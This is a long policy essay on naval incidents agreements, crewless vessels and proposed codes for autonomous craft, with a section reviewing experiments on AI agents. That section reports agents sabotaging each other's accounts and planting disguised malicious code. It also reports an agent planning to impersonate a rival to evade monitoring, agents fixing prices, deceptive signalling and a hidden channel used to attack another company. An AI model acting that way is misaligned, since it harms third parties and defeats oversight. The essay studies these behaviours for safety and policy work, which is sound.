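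### Do accidents at sea start wars?

The case for incidents agreements assumes that a collision or a misread gesture could lead to a much more serious conflict. Steven Stashwick, a former American naval officer, challenges this assumption in The Diplomat's *South China Sea* (2015). He points out that none of the hundreds of Cold War incidents led to more than a short diplomatic crisis. Governments often go to war because they have misjudged their chances of winning, but he finds no evidence that local clashes force them into wars they don't want.

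His most striking example is the South Korean warship Cheonan, which sank in March 2010, killing 46 sailors. South Korea concluded that North Korea had sunk it, but still chose a limited response. He also sees the use of coast guards in the South China Sea as a form of restraint, because lightly armed ships can jostle each other without being able to start a battle.

Bowers, who reached a similar conclusion three years later, explains why clashes at sea might be less likely to escalate than clashes on land. Ships can separate after a clash without giving up any territory. Reinforcements usually take time to arrive, and modern naval battles are short. The three between North and South Korea from 1999 to 2009 lasted about 14, 30 and 8 minutes. It can also take a long time to establish who was responsible, which gives both sides a chance to calm down. Investigators needed almost two months to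 attribute the sinking of the Cheonan.

These reasons are plausible, but the historical record is thinner than it looks. Bowers used a dataset of military disputes between states from 1993 to 2010. Of 445 disputes on land, six led to war. Of 116 at sea, excluding those around Korea, none did. Yet if disputes at sea had been exactly as dangerous as those on land, the chance of seeing no wars among 116 would still have been about 21%:

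*(439 ÷ 445)^116 ≈ 0.21*

So the difference could easily be luck. The absence of war in the Cold War record could also be luck. If incidents at sea had carried a 2% chance each year of causing a war between nuclear powers, a risk well worth reducing, the odds of getting through the 35 years in Bowers's count without such a war would still have been about even.

Bowers also cautions, according to Ocean News & Technology's *Will Maritime Clashes Between China and U.S. Lead to Escalation in East Asia?*, that the absence of land forces nearby could leave Chinese or American commanders freer to escalate a clash, because they would expect less serious strategic consequences. The lack of land forces could therefore make a fight at sea easier to start, even though it also keeps the fight from spreading.

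Stashwick's argument does undermine the strongest claims for INCSEA, such as one reviewer's statement, in a review of *Incidents at Sea*, that the agreement "contributed considerably to the Cold War staying cold". The two navies had already gone 27 years without an incident causing a war when they signed it, so the fact that none did afterwards is weak evidence that the agreement prevented one.

Stashwick sees the agreements mainly as evidence that neither the Americans nor the Soviets wanted an accidental war. He thinks reaching them mattered more than the rules they contained, which Admiral Zumwalt described as "little more than a reaffirmation" of the Rules of the Road. Stashwick concedes that the rules made hostile intent easier to read, because once both navies had agreed on how to confront each other safely, each could be more confident that any shooting was deliberate.

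Accidents are also worth preventing even when they don't start wars. The Soviet bomber crew of 1968, the Chinese pilot Wang Wei and the 290 people on Iran Air Flight 655 all died in encounters that their governments contained.

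## Crewless vessels and proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement

INCSEA protects a military aircraft only if it has people on board. *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Kahn, 2023) describes how two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper surveillance drone over the Black Sea for nearly half an hour on 14 March 2023. They dumped fuel over the drone's wings and sensors until one fighter clipped its propeller, and its operators had to crash it into the sea. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) notes that the Russians would have violated INCSEA if the drone had carried a crew.

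Neither side seems to have misread the situation that day. Operators controlled the Reaper throughout, and Russia later gave its pilots medals. If INCSEA had covered drones, the United States would have had stronger grounds for complaint but would probably still have lost the aircraft. Rules and signals could help more when a captain can't tell who, if anyone, is controlling a crewless craft.

### Ordered, programmed or broken

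If a crewless boat turns towards a warship, a remote operator may have ordered the turn, the boat's software may have initiated it, or something on board may have failed. The turn looks the same from the warship's bridge in each case.

Crewless boats have malfunctioned suddenly during US Navy tests in California. On 23 June 2025 a drone boat under tow accelerated without warning, capsized the support boat and threw its skipper into the water. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) mentions an inadvertent command and communication breakdowns between the boat's own systems and separate autonomy software. Within two months another drone boat stopped unexpectedly, and a third ran into it while operators were trying to diagnose a software problem, according to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California*. The captain of a foreign warship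 next to the first boat would have seen it suddenly speed up, with nobody aboard to tell him it was a mistake.

The gestures INCSEA bans, such as aiming guns, are also less informative when the boat itself is the weapon. A boat full of explosives only has to reach its target. Ukraine has badly damaged Russia's Black Sea Fleet with such boats. Marine Link's *US drone boats are unmanned and deployed in conflict with Iran* (2026) reports that the Americans were patrolling with crewless speedboats that could be used for surveillance or suicide attacks. A captain can't tell which by looking for trained guns, so he has to judge by distance, which may be short. At 30 knots, a boat takes about six and a half seconds to cross the 100-metre stand-off zone that the US Navy declared in the Middle East.

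A captain who radios a crewless boat may get no answer, because the boat may have no voice radio or may have lost its link to the operator. Even when the link works, remote control "sharply limits" what operators can perceive, according to the news site Breaking Defense, so an operator may not realise that the boat is alarming anyone. Silence from a crewless boat is therefore weak evidence of an attack, as it was from the Iranian airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988.

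### Firing at a machine

A captain also has less reason to hold his fire when nobody is aboard the other craft. Let L be the harm if he waits and the craft attacks, and C the harm if he fires at a craft that was no threat. If firing would stop the attack, he does better to fire only when the chance of attack exceeds:

*threshold = C ÷ (C + L)*

These numbers are illustrative. If a mistaken shot would kill a foreign crew, and he counts that as half as bad as being hit, the threshold is 33%. If it would only destroy a machine, and he counts that as a twentieth as bad, the threshold falls to about 5%. A 10% chance of attack would justify firing at the machine but not at the crewed ship.

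Owners can take more risks with crewless craft for the same reason. Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, sees an advantage in this because losing a machine causes less anger than losing a crew. Rival governments could therefore pressure each other and still back down after a loss. The loss of the Reaper supports his argument, since the United States didn't respond with force.

But people also tend to take more risks when they have less to lose. If losing a machine is a tenth as likely to cause a serious crisis as losing a crew, navies that lose ten times as many machines as they would have lost crews face the same overall danger. The Pentagon's 2023 Replicator initiative aimed to field thousands of autonomous craft within two years, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. Many of the vessels these craft meet will have people on board, and a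 collision could still kill those people.

### Two boats in the Red Sea

On 1 September 2022 the Iranian warship Jamaran seized two American Saildrone Explorers, small crewless vessels, in international waters in the Red Sea. *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022), from NAVCENT, the American naval command for the region, describes the vessels as unarmed and taking unclassified photographs at least four nautical miles from the nearest traffic lane. The Americans intercepted the Jamaran, which returned the vessels the next day.

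Iran's navy said it had found the vessels "abandoned" and had taken them to prevent accidents, according to the research organisation Crisis Group. That claim would have been implausible if the vessels had carried crews. But by the American account, Iran had tried to seize a similar vessel in the Gulf two days earlier. On 4 September the Iranian chief of staff, Bagheri, said that Iranian ships would not tolerate such craft in their routes and would deal with them in the same way again. His statement suggests a policy of removing American drones more than an effort to prevent accidents.

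Clear markings and a radio frequency for reaching the operator would make it harder to claim that a crewless vessel is abandoned, but they wouldn't stop a navy that wants to remove it anyway.

### Rules that assume somebody is aboard

CUES counts crewless aircraft as naval aircraft, but Shugart finds that it doesn't count crewless vessels as warships. The 2014 American–Chinese memorandum has a similar gap. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund Shugart's research, the memorandum defines a military vessel by referring to CUES and to Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires a warship to have a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline. A lawyer could argue that the people steering a boat from shore are its crew, but this is much harder to argue for a boat that steers itself.

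Private ownership also makes a crewless vessel's purpose harder to judge. A Lightfish, a small drone boat belonging to the Californian company Seasats, came close enough to a Chinese destroyer near the Philippines to film it, according to The War Zone's *Chinese Destroyer's Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat*. The destroyer's captain couldn't have told from the boat's movements whether it was working for a company or for the US Navy, which also uses privately operated drones.

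Other rules protect people on board, but the vulnerable parts of a crewless craft are its sensors and its radio link. The 2014 memorandum advises commanders not to shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its crew, but has no equivalent advice against blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its controls. It also says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but a crewless vessel may not be protected because it may not meet the definition of a military vessel.

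COLREGS also need updating, and Shugart lists subjects including lights, sound signals, distress signals, the role of the master and the responsibility of remote operators. Few laws deal specifically with crewless craft, and how the law treats these craft depends on whether they count as ships or vessels, according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, an article from the US Naval Postgraduate School.

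### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization has begun to answer these questions for merchant ships. Its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) announced that its safety committee had adopted a code for autonomous and remotely controlled ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It therefore does not cover warships or boats as small as a Saildrone.

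Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when he isn't on board. This means someone is accountable for a turn afterwards, though another captain still can't tell whether a person or a program chose it.

*MASS Code*, from IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, explains that the code sets safety goals and lets shipowners decide how to meet them. That is sensible while the technology is changing, but two ships that meet can't each choose their own way of avoiding a collision, so they still need COLREGS, the international collision regulations.

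The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Its committee planned to use a December 2026 session to work on a trial phase, in which governments will gain experience with the voluntary version. The timetable has slipped. *Autonomy and International Stability*, Shugart's 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave 2028 as the date for mandatory rules.

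### The proposals from 2021 to 2026

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They drew on INCSEA and on prize law, the old rules on which vessels warships and privateers could attack and how they had to treat the crews. Like autonomous craft, warships and privateers had to operate for long periods without new orders, so governments agreed in advance on how they should behave.

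Horowitz and Scharre worried that machines would be worse than officers at following a vague order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". They thought even the most advanced AI of the time could not understand such guidance. That is no longer true of the best AI systems, but their other concern still holds: a commander can't foresee every situation a craft will meet, and its programming may commit him to an action he would no longer choose.

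In 2023, Kahn focused on what happens after an accident. The two governments would need a way to settle who was responsible and an "off-ramp", a way to avoid a fight that neither wanted.

Shugart's 2024 version is meant for the United States and China and covers craft in the air and at sea. It includes remotely controlled craft as well as autonomous ones because observers can't tell them apart. He recommends that the United States first declare, preferably with allies such as Japan and Australia, that it will apply the existing codes to crewless craft. It would then negotiate small amendments with China, and finally a fuller set of measures.

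CNAS tested a draft at a workshop in 2023. Participants played through a crisis set in the Spratly Islands in 2030, with different groups assuming different measures were already in force. Founders Pledge reports that one participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all previous years. Shugart concluded from the exercises that the measures might not work in a full-blown crisis. The fullest version of his proposal lets either side exempt its craft at any time from every provision except a ban on carrying nuclear weapons.

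Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes an autonomous incidents agreement mainly as a forum for sharing information about where militaries deploy autonomous systems. He says INCSEA reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly", and expects the proposed agreement to work best in peacetime.

| Measure | Version | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
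| Rules of the road for autonomous craft | 2021 | Other crews can't predict what a machine will do |
| Notice of deployments | 2021, 2026 | Surprise meetings in disputed areas |
| Military consultation and a hotline | 2021 | Nobody is aboard to answer questions |
| Marks or broadcasts showing the degree of autonomy | 2021 | Observers can't tell whether a person is in control |
| Areas closed to autonomous craft | 2021 | Accidents near borders or airliners |
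| A promise not to fire first | 2021 | A machine could start a battle by mistake |
| A procedure after accidents | 2023 | Governments may retaliate before they know the cause |
| Working radio frequencies | 2024 | Calls may reach nobody |
| No blinding of sensors or control systems | 2024 | Existing bans protect only people |
| A signal for lost control | 2024 | A fault can look like an attack |
| Areas where crewless craft go unarmed | 2024 | Armed machines could make a crisis worse |
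| No nuclear weapons on crewless craft | 2024 | An accident could involve a nuclear weapon |

Horowitz and Scharre pointed out an advantage of the first proposal, which is that other navies can see whether a craft obeys a rule of conduct even if they can't see its code. The 2026 emphasis on sharing information gives up part of this advantage, because small craft are easy to hide and declarations about their deployment are therefore harder to check. Honest notice would still make an encounter with a drone less alarming.

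### Marks, closed areas and the promise not to fire first

A vessel's marking doesn't have to match the software that controls it. Horowitz and Scharre compare marking with a fighter pilot tipping his wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath. The other pilot can believe the signal because he can see the missiles. An owner, however, could put an "under human control" light on any boat. The light might also become inaccurate without any intent to deceive, because many remotely controlled craft will probably have software that takes over when an enemy jams the link.

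A light meaning "nobody aboard", together with a frequency for reaching the operator, would involve a smaller commitment and be easier to check. Broadcasts could carry the same information, though a hostile navy might fake them. The IMO has approved a new ship-tracking system, due to enter its rules in January 2028, with authentication that should make false identities harder to use.

A signal for lost control could build on the two red lights that a disabled ship already shows at night. A crewless vessel could switch them on automatically when it stops receiving its operator's commands. This would reveal a broken link but might miss a software error, because the faulty program may not detect that anything is wrong. An attacker could also switch on the lights and steer the vessel straight at a target, so a captain who sees the lights should get out of the way but can't safely assume that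 the danger is accidental.

Areas closed to autonomous craft would avoid some of these problems, because other navies can often see where a craft is. But such a rule is most needed in disputed waters, where withdrawing drones may look like giving up a claim. Shugart therefore suggests agreeing in advance on the types of area where crewless craft would go unarmed. Either military could then announce specific areas during a crisis. Checking that craft are unarmed would sometimes be difficult, since an observer may be able to see a missile under a drone's wing but not explosives inside a boat's hull.

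Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that a country could declare that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired on first. If every country did this and every craft worked properly, no autonomous craft would start a battle. But if each craft wrongly concluded that it was under fire once in 100,000 encounters, the chance of at least one firing by mistake over 10,000 meetings between two such craft would be about 18%. The promise is also a problem for a craft facing an explosive boat, since the first "shot" may be the boat hitting it.

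### Secrecy, proof and excuses

Governments may refuse to describe their autonomous craft because a rival could use the information. If a navy discloses that a boat steers itself, another navy can provoke it repeatedly and learn how its program reacts. Any weakness this reveals may exist in every boat with the same software. Horowitz also worries that openness could help a rival make its own AI more reliable, and expects the United States to be especially cautious because of competition with China.

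His answer is to start with technology that improves safety without improving combat performance. He compares this to permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but admits it is unclear how an AI equivalent would work. Rules of conduct avoid much of the difficulty, because a promise to keep 500 metres away reveals little that a rival couldn't learn by watching.

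Verification is a harder problem. Shugart's report for CNAS recommends rules about what others can check, such as position, speed, lights, broadcasts and everyday manoeuvres. It advises against relying on claims about whether a craft is autonomous or what it will do under attack. By that standard, the promise not to fire first is one of the weakest measures, because nobody can test it safely. Past good behaviour is also less reassuring from a crewless fleet than from a human crew, because an owner can change the whole fleet's conduct with one software update.

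Even a rule that is easy to check may fail if obeying it puts a vessel at too great a disadvantage. Horowitz and Scharre cite the submarines of the First World War, whose commanders stopped following prize law because it required them to surface, which exposed them to attack. The operator of a surveillance boat that depends on being hard to see has a similar reason to turn off its lights.

The last objection is that an agreement could make it easier for a government to order a drone to harass a ship and then blame the software. An equally serious problem is that a government whose software really has failed may find it hard to convince anyone. Horowitz thinks regular exchanges of information could build enough trust for a rival to believe a true explanation. Kahn wants an agreed baseline for responsibility, so that governments don't have to invent one during a crisis.

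The simplest rule would hold owners responsible for what their craft do, whatever the cause. An owner would have to change its orders after a deliberate approach, and repair the software or withdraw the craft after a fault. Repetition alone wouldn't prove bad faith, because a bug can cause the same dangerous turn repeatedly. But if the turns continue after the owner says it has fixed the bug, that explanation becomes much harder to believe.

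### Government positions

Chinese interest in the idea goes back at least to February 2020, when Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of the Chinese military called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI. He used INCSEA as an example, according to Horowitz and Scharre. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz reports that sixty countries have also endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. But in spring 2026 he still described an autonomous incidents agreement as something governments could negotiate.

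The United States did not look open to new restrictions in 2026. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) reported in March that the US Department of War wanted the most capable AI "without guardrails" to stay ahead of competitors. The department's dispute was with the AI company Anthropic and did not concern rules between navies. A rule of conduct at sea would restrict the department much less, because it could use any AI it liked as long as its boats kept their distance. Also in March, the Pentagon confirmed that its crewless speedboats were patrolling in the war with Iran, the first time it had acknowledged using such vessels in a conflict.

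## How AI agents read one another: experimental evidence

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, under instructions its owner set in advance. Two agents with different owners are in much the same position as the captains of 1967, because neither can see the other's orders. Many current agents run on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers can put several agents into a simulated crisis or a shared workspace, repeat the encounter dozens of times and change one condition at a time, which navies cannot do with real warships.

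### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight AI agents ran imaginary countries for 14 turns. The agents could negotiate, attack and send each other messages. Each game used one of five models for all eight countries and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began without an incident. Those models are now long out of date, and the study scored how violent the agents became without measuring how well they read each other.

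Payne (2026) studied signals directly in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced its own, and then chose a move that could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the moves on a scale that reached 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the moves, not their scores.

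Claude and GPT-5.2 followed through on their announced actions 72 to 75% of the time, while Gemini did so 50% of the time. Opponents rated Claude and GPT-5.2 "highly credible" in about half of their assessments and Gemini in 21%.

But Claude's signals were much less reliable in the middle of the scale than its average suggests. Its mildest moves matched its announcements 84% of the time, while those in the middle matched only 27% of the time and were more aggressive than announced 70% of the time. An opponent that judged Claude by its record in quiet turns would trust it most just as its signals became unreliable. Payne found that opponents failed to adjust, although their records of earlier turns showed the pattern. Navies could make the same mistake if they took years of honest signals about course changes and gunnery practice as proof that the other side would be honest in a crisis.

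GPT-5.2 misled Gemini in a different way. In one game with a deadline, it announced a serious escalation on turn 18 but acted much more mildly. On turn 19 it announced a nuclear campaign and chose one. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 tended not to carry out its threats, and it forecast a conventional attack. Both sides moved at once, so Gemini had to make its forecast before it could see the new announcement, which was honest but came too late to serve as a warning.

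Payne also built accidents into the simulation, which occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one and notified only the side whose move had changed. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games, and in the game just described, an accident turned GPT-5.2's campaign into full nuclear war. The opponent saw only the result, much as a captain sees a drone boat turn towards him without knowing whether its software has failed. Claude wrote that one of its accidents might "provide cover" for a deliberate escalation.

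Every game included signals, so we can't tell from Payne's results whether the agents would have done better or worse without them. The script probably also accounts for some of the violence, because it made one of the two leaders inclined to take risks, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment much closer to the Walker collisions. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. The company ran the experiment 120 times for each model it tested, and each run lasted four hours.

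Agents running on every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down their rivals' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Like the American and Soviet captains, the agents were following conflicting orders and mistook the conflict for hostility.

The captains could at least see which navy a ship belonged to. One of the agents planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. Under CUES, ships should begin by giving their name and nationality, but this would help little among agents that can easily use each other's names.

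How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had first won by force and then undone its victory. Truces became possible once the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Many then left notes apologising, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

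In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their users' tasks. This ended the fight peacefully, but a user might be unhappy to learn that their agent had agreed to drop its task.

Anthropic compared models but did not compare rules or communication channels, so the experiment doesn't show what a shared code would have added. Copies of one model may also work out each other's reasoning more easily than agents from different companies would.

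Newer models also handled false reports better. In another of the company's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. Nobody had warned the agent that a scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

### When messages help

Several experiments compare agents that can send messages with agents that can't. The results point in different directions.

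| Experiment | What the researchers measured | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player dilemma, neutral agents | Chance of returning to cooperation after both defect | 9% | 22% |
| Shared resource, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones | Deceptive agent's payoff per round | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| The same | Payoff of each of the other three | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | Share of the best possible result | 7% | 30% |
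| Clinic appointments, Claude Opus 5 | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 81% | 69.5% |

The first three rows come from *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026). The study used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents ran on the small model Gemma-3-12B. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without, and each game lasted 30 rounds. The game reversed 10% of moves at random, so a player couldn't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

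Two neutral agents could fall into endless retaliation when they had no way to exchange messages. Messages let them say what they meant to do next, and they returned to cooperation more often. In Payne's games an accident looked like a deliberate attack, and here a few words were often enough to restore cooperation.

Agents that the researchers had told to deceive promised to cooperate in 89% of the rounds in which they defected and 75% of the rounds in which they cooperated. The likelihood ratio of such a promise, for cooperation over defection, is 75 ÷ 89, or about 0.84, so a partner who knew the agent had been told to deceive should have treated the promise as weak evidence that the agent would defect. But the partner had to work out from the agent's behaviour whether it had been told to deceive.

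Deceptive agents gained the most in groups. In the shared-resource game, four agents each chose every round between harvesting apples and cleaning, which kept the supply going. A player in the two-player game could respond to a liar by no longer cooperating, but an agent that stopped cleaning also punished the other two honest agents. A deceptive agent could therefore keep making promises while the others did the cleaning.

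The last two rows come from *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which compared a single agent serving several people with teams in which each person had their own agent. The study tested up to five models on 77 scenarios, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario. The people competed for computing time, clinic appointments, group orders and bookings, or a place in a queue of software changes. In all four settings, the teams did worse than the single agent.

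On the computing budget task, a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 7% without messages and 30% with them, so messages closed about two-fifths of the gap. Rival navies can't put their ships under one commander, but the single agent's score gives an idea of how much is lost when control is divided. Part of the loss comes from missing information, because the single agent could see everyone's requests.

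In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages. They could still read shared patient notes and the appointment calendar, where they found much of what they needed to know about each other's work. This suggests that a good shared record can replace many direct messages.

Sending a message also doesn't ensure that anyone reads it in time. When personal assistants shared a group order or booking, the agent that completed it had almost always been sent the important request. Yet the request had reached the agent's working context in only 47 to 67% of runs by the time the agent committed. When the request arrived too late, the order or booking was much less likely to meet it. The American warnings to Flight 655 failed for a similar reason, since transmitting a call did not mean that the pilots had heard it.

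These assistants could also be unreliable without any instruction to deceive. Opus 5 teams made unsupported claims about a person in 58% of their runs, and Sonnet 5 teams did so in 53%. These figures are rough because Opus 5 counted the claims and the researchers hadn't checked its judgements against human ones.

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) found that agents began to exploit partners that were slow to respond, without being told to. Cooperation fell as the delay grew, then recovered when the delay became very long, because there were fewer cycles of exploitation.

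Agents that understand each other well can also harm other people. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Removing the channel made little difference because the agents could use prices as signals, and they matched each other's to the penny by watching a public list. Clear signals prevented a price war, so customers would have paid more.

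### Common instructions

Agents that share instructions can coordinate even without a leader. In the software queue tested by Paliskara and colleagues, separate agents achieved about 80% of the value of the best plan, compared with more than 90% for a single agent. The researchers then gave the agents a leader and a common order of priority, and told the leader to drop the last change in the queue. These teams reached 97%, in 15 runs per model. Opus 5 agents that knew the priority order did about as well without a leader.

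The clinic agents improved even more with better instructions. The researchers told them to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, to act on relevant information even if it came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams then did better than the single agents, but the single agents hadn't received the new instructions, so the comparison favours the teams.

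These rules told agents what to do in a situation they would face. Bans were less effective. When the researchers told the personal assistants not to override each other or complete an order too early, Claude teams improved but kept overriding each other. Those instructions resemble INCSEA's bans on certain gestures, but an important difference is that no superior officer read complaints afterwards.

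A technical check on the same task helped more clearly. The researchers reran orders that had gone wrong, but prevented the agent from completing an order until it had read all its messages. The order then met the request in 73% of Opus 5 runs and 62% of Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 45.5% and 30% when the orders were rerun without the check. Unlike an instruction to read messages, the check did not rely on the agent to comply.

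Giving every agent the same information can also make them collide. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a test in which groups of nine agents shared capacity for at most eight jobs. In some groups every agent received the same number, and in others each agent received a different one.

When each agent in a group received a different number, groups running on the models Sol and Gemini both completed 7.25 jobs on average. When all the agents in a group received the same number, the average fell to 5.12 for Sol and 5.50 for Gemini. Agents running on a third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number they received. Similar agents tend to make the same choice at the same moment, so they need something that gives them different roles, as COLREGS does for ships.

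*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested shared documents and group chats on teams that had one owner and one goal. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all agents running on the same model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents sacrificed. They tested five Claude models, running each model about 30 times in each arrangement.

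Teams generally built less safe programs than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it. Much of the gap arose because agents kept to their own part and didn't test the whole program, or noticed that it was missing patients and left the problem to another agent. Letting all nine agents talk in a group chat helped some models but wasn't reliable.

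A written safety specification alone did a little better, but its effect was still modest and uneven. The reliable solution combined the document with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Agents with different owners could share the document fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to agree on a lead with the power to change everyone's work.

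### Commitments and visible rules

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to make cooperation worthwhile for agents told to maximise their own points. They tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and ran each match-up three times. On their scale, 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
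|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past moves | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 |
| A contract that moves points between players | 0.80 |

Contracts did best, but the game enforced them automatically. Rival governments have no such enforcer, and owners of AI agents would have one only if they accepted a common platform or court. Repeated meetings need no outside authority, and they worked much better than reputation among changing partners. This result applies better to INCSEA, in which the same two navies face each other year after year, than to a code shared by 21 countries.

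Agents scored lower when their information about a partner's past also included the records of that partner's earlier partners, possibly because the models handled long histories badly.

An agent could instead let others read its rules in advance. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to read 239 short programs for playing the prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

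They then had agents using the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play against each other, in ten runs of ten rounds each. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Agents told to deceive didn't score much better than their opponents. But agents could still change their programs between rounds, so the program an opponent had read might already be out of date.

Most owners would probably describe their agents' rules in ordinary language. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, wrote nine such descriptions, ranging from "always share" to "share only with those who would share with me". For each pair, a language model read both descriptions and decided whether one side would share a sum of money with the other or keep it all. Conditional cooperators, which shared with other cooperators and refused exploiters, did best.

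The model sometimes misread a cooperative strategy and refused to share with it. With the sums Glass used, being refused cost a player about five times as much as sharing did, so cooperative players had a strong reason to write rules that others couldn't misunderstand. However, a single model interpreted all nine documents in each tournament. Agents from different companies might read the same sentence differently, and a common code would have to solve that problem.

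### From simulations to deployed agents

The researchers created the conflict in these experiments, so the results can show what agents do when their orders clash, but not how often orders clash in ordinary use. An agent judging a suspicious action would need to know that frequency, just as a captain needs similar information when another ship trains its guns on him.

The simulations also largely leave out the agents' owners. A company whose agent disabled another firm's accounts could face a lawsuit or lose a customer, and it would probably change the agent's instructions. Most of the simulations last a few hours or a few dozen turns and have no equivalent of INCSEA's annual review, so they can't show whether complaints between owners would improve behaviour over months. They also don't show how a result will carry over to newer models, as the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 makes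 clear.

There is little evidence from real deployments. Anthropic writes that behaviour it had seen in a real deployment inspired the experiment with three programming languages, but it doesn't say what happened or whose agents were involved. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) reviews several serious cases from the previous year. Most involved agents working together when they were supposed to work separately, and in one, agents used a hidden message board to help each other attack another company's systems. Better communication between agents could prevent some clashes, but it could also make that kind of cooperation easier.

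## What an encounter code for AI agents would contain

Suppose a ticket seller depends on another company's payment service. Before a big concert goes on sale, the seller's AI agent runs a load test, sending a rapid burst of requests to see whether the service can cope. The payment company's own agent guards the service. Its standing rules let it block traffic that looks like an attack and, if the traffic continues, retaliate by cancelling the sender's access keys and reporting the sender's addresses to a blocklist shared by many companies. The companies, times, numbers and messages in this example are illustrative.

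### The load test without a code

At 2:00 a.m. the seller's traffic jumps from 20 requests a second to 2,000. Attackers often flood a service to knock it offline, so within ten seconds the defending agent blocks the addresses sending the requests. The seller's agent, which has orders to finish the test, mistakes the errors for a network fault and continues from other rented servers. To the defender, this looks like an attacker dodging a block. At 2:01 it cancels the seller's keys and reports the new addresses. Nobody at either company is awake, and when the concert goes on sale at nine, no customer can pay.

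Both agents followed their orders, as the American and Soviet captains did in 1967. The defender also had little information. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that when an agent probes a company's API (the interface other programs use to reach its service), the company has a record of the requests but no direct way to connect them to the responsible operator. In this case the keys belonged to the seller, but the defender couldn't tell whether the seller was running a test, its agent had malfunctioned or a thief had stolen the keys.

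### The same test with a code

The code in this table is also an illustration. Its steps come from the naval agreements, and only the right-hand column describes things that exist.

| Step | What happens in the example | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, 1:50 a.m. | The seller's agent proves which company it works for | Signed credentials, and a draft standard for signing web requests |
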